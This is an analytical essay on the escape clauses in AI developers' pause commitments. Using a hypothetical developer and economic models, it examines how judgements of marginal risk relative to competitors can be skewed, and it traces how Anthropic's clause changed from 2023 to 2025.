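# Exception clauses in AI developers' pause commitments and the self-assessment of marginal risk

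## Pause commitments and the clauses that suspend them

A frontier AI safety framework sets out how a developer of highly capable AI models will test them for severe risks and what it will do about the risks it finds. Most frameworks focus on AI that helps with biological or chemical weapons, helps with cyberattacks, or speeds up AI research itself. Many include a pause commitment, a promise to stop or delay training or release until the right protections are in place. Several also include an escape clause, which lets the developer depart from its commitment under stated conditions. Typically the condition is that a competitor has a similar model with weaker protections, so that one more such model would add little to the danger.

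METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first one that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have joined them since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted thirteen two months earlier because it included Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, another six organisations, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had agreed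 to the Seoul commitments but had not yet published a framework.

The number may be higher now, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most other risk management in the field is still voluntary. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller, updated frameworks but finds that these have "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

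### The if-then structure

A framework's core rule is that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the developer needs certain protections before going any further. Suppose a developer called Larkspur has just trained a model called Larkspur 3.

Larkspur's framework contains a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protections. Larkspur has set it at the point where a model can significantly help people with a basic science degree to make and use a biological weapon. (Anthropic has used a threshold much like this, and its name for the matching set of protections is ASL-3.)

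Larkspur next evaluates the model. Biologists ask it questions about laboratory work. Larkspur then runs an uplift trial, in which one group of novices plans a difficult procedure with the model's help and another plans it with only a search engine. The testers also try to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak attempt would make it look safer than it is. If the novices with the model get twice as many steps right, somebody at Larkspur has to decide whether that counts as significant help. The answer is often unclear in real cases too. Williams and colleagues recount that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the ASL-3 protections while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold.

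Larkspur decides that the model has crossed the threshold, which means the required safeguards now apply. These are filters and monitoring against misuse, and security strong enough to stop a thief from copying the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. The filters are ready, but the security work will take another four months.

So Larkspur waits, and this wait is the pause. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine contain conditions for halting release and eight contain conditions for halting development, which is a stronger commitment because the company then can't build the next model even in private. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates the two cases. At its "High" level, safeguards against misuse must be in place before release, and at its "Critical" level, safeguards are also required during development. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry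 body whose members are large developers, words the duty less firmly, describing frameworks as setting thresholds at which work "may be paused".

Pauses do happen. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra might meet the Critical level for cyberattacks. By November, OpenAI had paused some internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

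### Absolute and marginal risk

Whether one more model is dangerous depends on what it is compared with. Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, and marginal risk is how much a model changes that total relative to a baseline, the situation chosen for comparison.

Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack in a given year is 1.0% in a world without AI and 2.0% once Larkspur 3 is on the market alongside everyone else's models. The absolute risk is then 2.0%, and the marginal risk relative to a world without AI is one percentage point. The difference is measured in percentage points because the same relative increase does more harm when the baseline is higher. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

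Older safety-critical industries often set absolute limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American aviation rules, which limit the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight to one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers have no comparable limit, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little data for estimating total risk. Developers therefore use a model's abilities as a stand-in for risk, and often ask only how much risk the model adds. Williams and colleagues consider this sensible in general, and it's hard to disagree, since a developer that had to answer for every biological risk in the world, including those that predate its model, could release nothing.

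The first problem is the choice of baseline. The examples below compare one hypothetical model with four different baselines, assuming each time that the risk in the world after its release is 2.0%.

| Baseline | Yearly risk in the baseline world | Marginal risk of Larkspur 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 1.0 points |
| The models of 2023 | 1.1% | 0.9 points |
| The developer's previous model, Larkspur 2 | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
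| A competitor's current model | 1.9% | 0.1 points |

If Larkspur tolerates an increase of up to 0.2 points, it must hold the model back under three of these baselines and may release it under the last, even though the model is the same in every row.

Comparing risk against a baseline without AI captures all the risk that AI has added. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to build such a baseline. Researchers first estimate each step of an attack without language models, using historical frequencies and case studies, and then estimate how much language models add. This method works poorly for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, because there is no historical rate of such events without AI to start from.

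Using a past year as the baseline gives nearly the same answer if the year is early enough. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A fixed year is attractive because the baseline doesn't change over time.

Comparing a model with the developer's previous one helps show what an update has changed. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way in 2024. But the baseline rises with every release, so each upgrade in a series of modest ones can look harmless.

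A competitor's model also changes, and the developer has no control over it. Of the thirteen organisations that Williams and colleagues examined, at least six refer to a comparison with competitors' models, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Other industries rarely reason like this. European transport regulation does have a relative standard, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, but regulators have presumably already accepted that state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to relax a safety measure because a rival has killed more people.

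The comparison is most convincing when the competitor's model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, because nobody can then withdraw it. An open release adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, by the reasoning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The paper also cautions that a comparison made on release day does not rule out later harm, since users can still train the safety protections out of the model.

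Moving baselines also let risk build up. If each new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the existing risk, every model passes Larkspur's limit of 0.2, but ten releases raise the risk from 1% to 2%. If developers instead let each release add a tenth of the existing risk, the growth compounds, and ten releases raise it from 1% to about 2.6%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this pattern, in which each model looks incrementally safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable, and adds that developers are inconsistent about stating which kind of baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that overall risk could grow exponentially if existing models serve as the baseline. Neither work measures an actual rise. Still, the arithmetic is simple enough that those who prefer a moving baseline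 seem to bear the burden of explaining what would stop risk from building up.

Another question is whether assessments of marginal risk should count models that competitors haven't released yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if they do, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Three ways a framework can release the developer

Larkspur is four months away from having the security it promised, but it still has three ways to release the model without breaking its framework.

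Larkspur can invoke an exception. It accepts that the model has crossed the threshold and that the safeguards are missing, then declares that a rival already has an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, and lowers its own requirement. Anthropic had such a clause in the versions of its policy from October 2024 through 2025, and OpenAI adopted one in April 2025. When a company invokes an exception, there is a record, at least on paper, that it set aside a requirement for a stated reason, and OpenAI's policy obliges it to acknowledge this publicly.

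A comparison written into the threshold has a less visible effect. Suppose Larkspur had defined its threshold from the start as significantly more help than people can get from existing tools, including other companies' models. With capable rivals on the market, Larkspur 3 might never cross it. No requirement would then take effect, so Larkspur would have nothing to suspend or announce, and an outsider would see only a model that fell below the threshold. Meta defines its thresholds by what a model would "uniquely enable". Microsoft considers the help a model gives beyond currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's wording covers existing tools in general, which may or may not include other models.

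Finally, Larkspur can revise the framework by publishing a new version with a lighter security requirement, then release the model under that version. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, as one would expect given how fast the technology and the methods for testing it change. The texts change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and five of the nine date from 2026. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added a sentence making its adoption of the protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and it removed the sentence in September. OpenAI (2026) published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by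 August the company was rewriting the older Preparedness Framework.

A revision can tighten a framework as easily as loosen it, so a high number of versions doesn't by itself prove that a framework has weakened. But a pause commitment may last only until the next revision. OpenAI added its competitor clause in a revision; its first framework, from 2023, had none.

### The case for escape clauses

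A company that takes these dangers seriously can still want such a provision for good reasons and in good faith.

If Larkspur keeps its word and waits, the yearly risk in the example is 1.9% during those months instead of 2.0%, a very small gain. Meanwhile, the customers who wanted Larkspur 3 go to the rival with weaker protections. Their money helps fund the rival's next model, and the rival may reach the next dangerous ability first. If it does, total risk could end up higher than if Larkspur had never paused. Larkspur's engineers would also have spent time protecting against something any attacker could get elsewhere, when they might have worked on protections that matter more.

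Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay in November 2026 that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On those figures, a leading developer that waited four months could lose its place. OpenAI has made a similar complaint from experience. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, which hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

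Defenders of escape clauses can also argue that they are more candid than an unconditional promise. Few people would believe a company that promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. If the company is going to reconsider under pressure anyway, it seems better to publish the conditions beforehand, so that outsiders can challenge them, than to find an excuse at the time.

The case for an escape clause is strongest for misuse where a free substitute really exists, and much weaker for loss of control, where every additional unsafe model is another chance for something to go wrong. The commercial cost of pausing alone is also less certain than the argument requires. Amodei's essay announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's share price is weak evidence, and many safeguards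 would take longer than six weeks. Still, a leading developer evidently thought it could afford to slow down before its rivals had agreed to. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI would prefer common standards, so that developers lose nothing by being careful. Such standards would remove much of the need for an escape clause, but the case for having one stands until they exist.

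The difficulty is that the developer itself judges whether the condition for release is met. It also profits if the answer is yes.

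## Why a developer may understate its own marginal risk

Whether a developer benefits from giving a low estimate of its marginal risk depends on what it gains from the estimate and what it loses if someone proves it wrong. A small model compares the two, using made-up numbers for illustration only.

Suppose Larkspur gains an amount G if it reports a low marginal risk and releases its model now instead of waiting for the missing safeguards. If the report is false, outsiders have a probability q of proving that it is, in which case Larkspur loses F through fines, lost contracts and damaged reputation. A false report loses Larkspur qF on average, so Larkspur gains on average from misreporting whenever G is greater than qF.

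If G is 100, F must exceed 1,000 to deter Larkspur when q is 0.1, and 10,000 when q is 0.01. A penalty that large may be impossible to impose. If the company is worth 5,000, it can't lose 10,000, so no fine will deter it.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a similar problem, in which one party knows how a project turned out and the other can find out only through a costly audit. He showed that random audits can work better than a fixed rule. They can be very rare if the penalty for cheating is harsh enough, though with no audits at all, nothing deters cheating. But audits that rare require a penalty with no upper limit, and bankruptcy limits a company's losses.

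Townsend's simpler contract has a fixed rule under which the lender audits the borrower only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay the agreed sum. For safety frameworks, this would mean leaving Larkspur alone while it keeps its normal safeguards and auditing it whenever it claims an exception. The escape clauses of Anthropic and OpenAI, as Williams and colleagues quote them, don't require an outside audit at that point, though OpenAI promises to share information showing that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

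### Why a false report is hard to prove

Townsend's model assumes that an audit reveals the truth without error, but an audit of Larkspur might not. Suppose the evidence supports any estimate of the yearly risk from 0.5% to 4%, and Larkspur's limit is 1%. Larkspur reports 0.9%. Another team might have reported 3%, but 0.9% is a defensible reading of the evidence, and no auditor can show that it is a lie. The probability q is the chance that a report is audited multiplied by the chance that the audit can prove a false report false. If only one audit in a hundred could do so, q would be 0.01 even if every report were audited.

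Waiting to see what happens doesn't do much to show which figure is right either. If the true risk is 4% a year, there is still about a 66% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe. If it is 0.9%, the chance is about 91%, so ten years without one is only weak evidence for the lower figure. If a catastrophe does happen, Larkspur can reply that a 0.9% risk allowed for it.

Many frameworks don't set numerical risk limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider it reviewed below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that thresholds often use subjective language. If the limit is "significant" help rather than a number such as 1%, it's hard to say what would count as a false report.

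In the plainest case of deliberate misstatement, Larkspur's scientists settle on 3% and a manager writes 0.9%. Outsiders have some chance of proving this, because there are drafts, messages and employees who know about the change. Larkspur could also arrive at 0.9% without anyone lying.

A motivated choice among defensible estimates leaves much less evidence. Suppose the team tries three methods and gets 0.7%, 0.9% and 3%. Somebody correctly points out that the 3% estimate relies on a pessimistic assumption, so the report uses 0.9%. Nobody looks as hard for weaknesses in the other two methods. Everyone involved may sincerely believe the result. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors', and that competitive pressure could reinforce these biases.

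Even a small difference in priorities can have this effect. In *Skewed Information Transmission*, Dilmé (2018) considers an adviser and a decision-maker who want the same thing but disagree about whether overestimating or underestimating is the worse mistake. They can communicate fully if the adviser sees the truth perfectly, but even slight noise in what the adviser sees makes their communication significantly imprecise. A developer is in much the same position if it loses four months to a false alarm while other people bear most of the harm from a missed danger, and its evidence is very noisy.

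Larkspur can also choose not to investigate thoroughly. If it skips the expensive uplift trial, nobody calculates the 3%. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) extends the standard theory of advice to experts who must spend resources to gather their information. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to learn about, and find that an expert who also makes the decision learns which option is best for himself and chooses it. Safety frameworks mostly work this way, because the same company chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides on the release.

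A heavy fine for knowingly false reports would deter a manager from changing a risk estimate of 3% to 0.9%. It could also discourage estimating the risk in the first place, since the company would be safest if it had no record of the 3% figure.

### What an interested report can still convey

Readers know that Larkspur has an interest in how its marginal risk is assessed, so they can discount what it reports. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed how much such a report can still convey. In their model, an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Reports can be more informative when their interests are closer.

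*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024) gives a version that is easy to apply to Larkspur. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and a government wants to set restrictions at the same level as the risk. Larkspur wants them 0.1 lower. Exact reports can't work, because if the government believed them, Larkspur would lower every figure by 0.1. The government would learn to add 0.1 back, and Larkspur would then understate the risk by more.

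A choice between two messages can work, with "low" for risks below 0.7 and "high" for risks above it. The government then sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 after "low" and 0.85 after "high". If the risk is exactly 0.7, Larkspur would like restrictions of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. It prefers to send "low" below 0.7 and "high" above 0.7, so it has no reason to lie. But "low" now covers everything from harmless to fairly dangerous. If Larkspur wanted restrictions at least 0.25 lower than the government wants, even two messages would fail, and its reports would carry no information.

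The problem is worse because an escape clause requires only a yes or a no. Wolitzky notes that if the sender always wants the same answer, the receiver learns nothing from the message. This would apply to a developer that wanted to release its model however dangerous it was.

Larkspur probably isn't that reckless, because a catastrophe could destroy the company too. If the release adds one percentage point to the chance of losing a company worth 5,000, the expected loss is 50, which is still less than Larkspur's gain of 100. At three points the expected loss is 150, and Larkspur would hold the model back for its own sake. The conflict arises below two points, where Larkspur gains on average while the public bears most of the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this risk to the public the hazard externality, and separates it from two other reasons to race,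 which are discounting the future and competing with rivals.

The theory also assumes that sending a message, true or false, carries no direct penalty and that nobody can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Real risk reports seem to fall between the two. Outsiders can repeat some of Larkspur's tests, and a suspicious reader can treat a missing test as a bad sign. The overall risk estimate is much harder to check, so it is closer to what the theory assumes.

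### Three quantities that can be bent

Larkspur has more room to reach a convenient answer when it compares itself with competitors. Williams and colleagues divide the judgement into three steps: whether the rival's model has crossed the threshold, whether its safeguards are equivalent, and whether weaker safeguards at Larkspur would meaningfully raise total risk. Each step requires an estimate that Larkspur can skew in its own favour.

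A developer can overstate a rival's capability, for example by taking the rival's marketing at face value. It can also understate the rival's safeguards by treating any it can't see as missing, although companies keep some safeguards confidential and others don't show in a model's behaviour. And it can understate its own addition to the risk. Anthropic's clause called for this addition to be "small" and OpenAI's requires that it not "meaningfully" increase overall risk, but neither clause sets a numerical limit. Even an honest assessor would find these judgements difficult.

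Small changes in a developer's assumptions add up. Suppose Larkspur 4 would add 1.0 percentage point of risk if the rival's model didn't exist. The rival's model already matches 80% of its dangerous ability, and 80% of attackers can get past the rival's safeguards, so 64% of the danger (80% × 80%) is already available elsewhere. The marginal risk of Larkspur 4 is the remaining 36% of 1.0 point, or 0.36 points.

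| Quantity | Plain estimate | Convenient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability that the rival's model matches | 80% | 90% |
| Attackers who get past the rival's safeguards | 80% | 90% |
| Risk Larkspur 4 would add without the rival | 1.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Marginal risk of Larkspur 4 | 0.36 points | 0.17 points |

Under its limit of 0.2 points, Larkspur must hold the model back if it uses the plain estimates but may release it if it uses the convenient ones. No single adjustment would have been enough to permit release. Anyone objecting would have to dispute three modest adjustments, two of them concerning another company's model.

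### How one relaxation leads to another

A developer can sometimes invoke an exception based only on a forecast of what a rival will do. Anthropic's October 2024 clause, for example, applied if another developer had passed or was "on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Suppose Larkspur and a rival, Marlow, both have clauses like this, and both are four months away from the security they promised. Larkspur hears that Marlow may release early, so it lowers its own requirement and prepares to release. Marlow hears about this and does the same. Both then release, each because it expected the other to. Afterwards, each can point to the other's release as proof that its forecast was right, although both might have waited if they had trusted each other to.

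A rule that a developer must stay more protective than the rival it cites would prevent two companies from each citing the other to justify an exception, since they can't both be the stricter one. OpenAI's clause has such a rule, but Anthropic's did not.

The same kind of trap appears in recent economic models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the firms get too far ahead of safety, both face a common disaster. They race forever when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and holding back can both be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, the result is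 a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up first. Understatement would probably make this worse, since a firm that has convinced itself that the risk is low will act accordingly.

Standards can fall across the industry even if only one developer relaxes its safeguards at first. Suppose six developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and one of them drops to 50%. The other five can now cite it, although their own models haven't changed. Williams and colleagues describe this problem with a single "defector" and conclude that the comparison lets the least responsible company set the baseline for everyone. OpenAI's rule would still let its own rate fall to as low as just above 50%.

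A little experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players appear to have chosen the unsafe option more often after their rival had just done so. Their own previous choice had no clear effect by itself. This result fits the theory, but a simplified game can't show how a company with lawyers, a board and a published framework would behave.

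*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how the pressure grows with the number of competitors. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

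Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

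When μ and enmity (e) are both 1, teams in a two-team race settle on a safety level of 0.5, and teams in a five-team race settle on 0.2. Halving enmity raises the five-team level to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach such levels step by step, each cutting safety slightly in response to the others' cuts. Their model doesn't include safety frameworks, but an escape clause would allow a developer to make these cuts without breaking its commitment.

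Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowing about rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability and about 67% if everyone knows everyone's. This is a problem for escape clauses, which give developers a reason to watch each other closely. Fudenberg and Koh conclude nearly the opposite, that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The difference probably comes from timing. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the situation of frontier developers, who release new systems every few months.

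### What a strict pause commitment would change

Deleting the escape clause moves the distortion from the comparison to the threshold, because Larkspur also decides whether its model has crossed it. Without the clause, Larkspur gains 100 by deciding that the help novices got in the uplift trial wasn't "significant".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund that the Centre for the Governance of AI updated in March 2026, describes both incentives. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision, explains this reasoning at greater length. Williams and Freund add that keeping the pause commitment and using the escape clause would have created "a perverse incentive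 to argue that the marginal increase in risk was small". They preferred Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment openly, but note that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting.

An escape clause has the advantage that Larkspur can admit its model is dangerous without automatically having to stop, so it has less reason to hide the danger, and the public at least learns about it. But a false claim about a threshold is probably easier to expose than one about marginal risk. A threshold claim concerns one model, which outside researchers can test once it is on sale. They would also need to know about a competitor's confidential safeguards to expose a false claim about marginal risk. This makes the strict commitment look better for released models, but not for those a developer uses only internally, which outsiders can't test without its permission.

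Developers don't always act on the incentive to understate their risk. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 might meet a higher threshold, and OpenAI disclosed the same about Astra, though neither company was yet certain.

### What pushes towards caution

Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and skilled staff, and it offers some protection after an accident. In the model at the start of this section, G is therefore smaller, because Larkspur loses some trust when it releases early. If G falls from 100 to 60 and q is 0.01, F must still exceed 6,000. Raising q to 0.1 as well would cut that to 600, so a better chance of proof helps more than a moderate loss of business.

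Employees are probably the best source of such proof, because they see the discarded estimates and know which tests the company decided not to run. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's policy gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations, and the company shares unredacted versions of its risk assessments with many of them. These measures make a deliberate lie risky, but they are less effective against a choice shaped by motivated reasoning that the staff themselves believe in.

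Customers care most about failures that affect them directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. A safer model saves these businesses money, so they will pay more for it, and the supplier profits from safety even if nobody blames it for accidents. But the supplier doesn't capture the full benefit and may invest too little in safety. Tsoy doesn't consider catastrophic risks, which are the ones pause commitments address, and a travel agency has little reason to pay extra for protection against biological weapons.

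A developer would also bear only part of the reputational damage from an accident it caused. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the American nuclear accident of 1979, could devastate the whole industry. Every developer therefore has an interest in preventing one. But because careful developers would share the damage, the threat deters any single company less than the total damage would suggest.

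Legal liability could be a stronger restraint, because a court may not accept the argument from marginal risk at all. A company that recognises a danger and adds safeguards, then weakens them because a competitor's are weaker, will struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare the marginal-risk argument to the case of someone who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause their disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the owners liable.

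## Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic wrote the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with advice from METR, then called ARC Evals. It took effect on 19 September 2023, and a week later METR published its own account of what such a policy should contain. Both texts have an escape clause, but METR's would be much more unpleasant for a developer to use.

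### The admission in METR's proposal

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) considers what happens if careful developers slow down while careless ones rush ahead. It would let a careful developer keep scaling (making its models more capable) if the developer believes that the risks from other developers' scaling are unacceptably high and has exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. While scaling, the developer would have to keep working with governments on limits that would apply to everyone, itself included.

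The developer must also tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling "is no longer safe". It has to be clear that the danger is immediate and comes partly from the developer's own systems.

Suppose Larkspur is still four months away from the security it promised and wants to use this clause. Its chief executive would have to tell every employee that the company is building something unsafe. Some of them would resign, and some would probably talk to journalists. The government would have a warning from the company itself, which would be awkward to ignore. The admission would also count against Larkspur in court if the model later hurt someone.

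In the earlier example, outsiders had a 1% chance of exposing a false report, so only a penalty above 10,000 could deter Larkspur from making one. Larkspur loses something every time it makes the admission, so a loss just above its gain of 100 is enough to deter it. If waiting would be a real disaster that Larkspur would accept a loss of 1,000 to avoid, it would still make the admission and go ahead, which is roughly what an escape clause is for.

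The admission also means that Larkspur can use METR's clause only by arguing that its model is dangerous, which few companies would claim falsely to get a product out. A clause based on marginal risk would instead require it to argue that its model adds little danger, which it would like everyone to believe anyway. METR seems to have expected developers to dislike admitting danger. It wrote that they would still prioritize protective measures, "to avoid having to explicitly move forward with dangerous AI".

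The proposal's weakness is that a developer may not know whether its scaling is unsafe. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, has since said that he would tone down the language about immediate and unacceptable risk. His example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic gave the ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in that position couldn't honestly announce an immediate catastrophic danger or call its model safe.

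Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) contains a much shorter escape clause. It would let a developer stop keeping its commitments if someone who doesn't keep them "is close to building more capable models than ours". This was sample wording in an introductory paper that referred readers to METR for more detailed language, so Karnofsky may have left out the admission only to be brief. But a company that copied his sentence would not have to explain to anyone why it had stopped keeping its commitments.

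Karnofsky's wording applies only when a rival is about to overtake the developer, so a leading developer couldn't cite a weaker competitor, however careless. He hoped that the situation wasn't imminent, because he expected the next generation's most capable models to come from a few developers that had shown interest in such commitments.

### Version 1.0 and the extreme emergency

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling or delay new releases whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with its safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

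The exception appears among the rules for updating the policy. Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency. Its example is a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that it will probably cause an imminent global catastrophe if not stopped, and where AI would help in the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with government authorities, and would present its case publicly as far as possible.

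Under this argument, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions because a stronger model might help prevent the catastrophe, not because one more dangerous model would make no difference. The argument therefore has little to do with marginal risk. Larkspur couldn't use such a clause to avoid four months of security work just because Marlow had released something similar. The words "such as" allow for other emergencies, but those would presumably have to be about as extreme.

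Version 1.0 also explicitly ruled out the comparison with competitors, in a footnote that defined Anthropic's safety levels by risk relative to a baseline that excludes other advanced AI systems. A model could move down a level if defences improved or if dangerous information became more widely available. But other companies' language models didn't count towards that availability, because counting them could lead to a "race to the bottom". Anthropic added that a catastrophic risk from someone else's model would not make the same risk from its own model acceptable.

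### The footnote of October 2024

Williams and colleagues trace a broader clause to Anthropic's October 2024 update. The clause appears in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025), and version 2.2 (May 2025) repeats it word for word.

The footnote lets Anthropic lower the "Required Safeguards". It doesn't mention pausing, but a pause lasts only until those safeguards are in place, so lowering the requirement can end the pause. Without the footnote, if Anthropic lacked the required safeguards and couldn't find an adequate interim measure, it would have to withdraw a released model or, where the problem was security, delete the model's weights. It also couldn't train an equally capable model until the security was ready.

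The competitor condition, which concerns what someone else has done, covers any "actor in the frontier AI ecosystem". The actor no longer has to be clearly bad, and it doesn't need to have a dangerous model yet if it is "on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic doesn't define "imminently" or specify what evidence it would need, so a rival's announcement of a large training run might be enough.

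The rival must also lack measures "equivalent to the Required Safeguards". This compares the rival's measures with the safeguards Anthropic's policy requires, which may be stronger than the ones Anthropic has. Suppose Larkspur and Marlow have identical filters and are both four months behind on security. Marlow is no more careless than Larkspur, but it falls short of Larkspur's requirement. Larkspur could therefore cite Marlow under this wording.

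Anthropic then has to consider the rival's actions "a serious risk for the world" and its own addition to the risk "small". It wrote that it might lower its safeguards "because" the increase attributable to it would be small. A careful company would treat that reason as a condition too, but the footnote doesn't require Anthropic to estimate the increase first.

The word "might" allows Anthropic to lower its safeguards but doesn't require it to. The footnote sets no minimum level for the lowered safeguards and no end date for the reduction, so Anthropic wouldn't have to restore the safeguards once the rival had caught up.

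The two duties attached to the clause are stated with the firmer word "will". Anthropic will acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and will "invest significantly" in making a case to the US government for regulation that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The acknowledgement is weaker than METR's. Larkspur could satisfy it by stating that AI systems, including its own, pose a serious and growing risk to the world, which would not surprise people who follow the industry. It wouldn't have to identify the model or the missing safeguard, or admit that going ahead was unsafe. METR also wanted a developer to try hard for regulation before using the clause, while Anthropic promised to do so after using it, when it would already have the benefit of not waiting.

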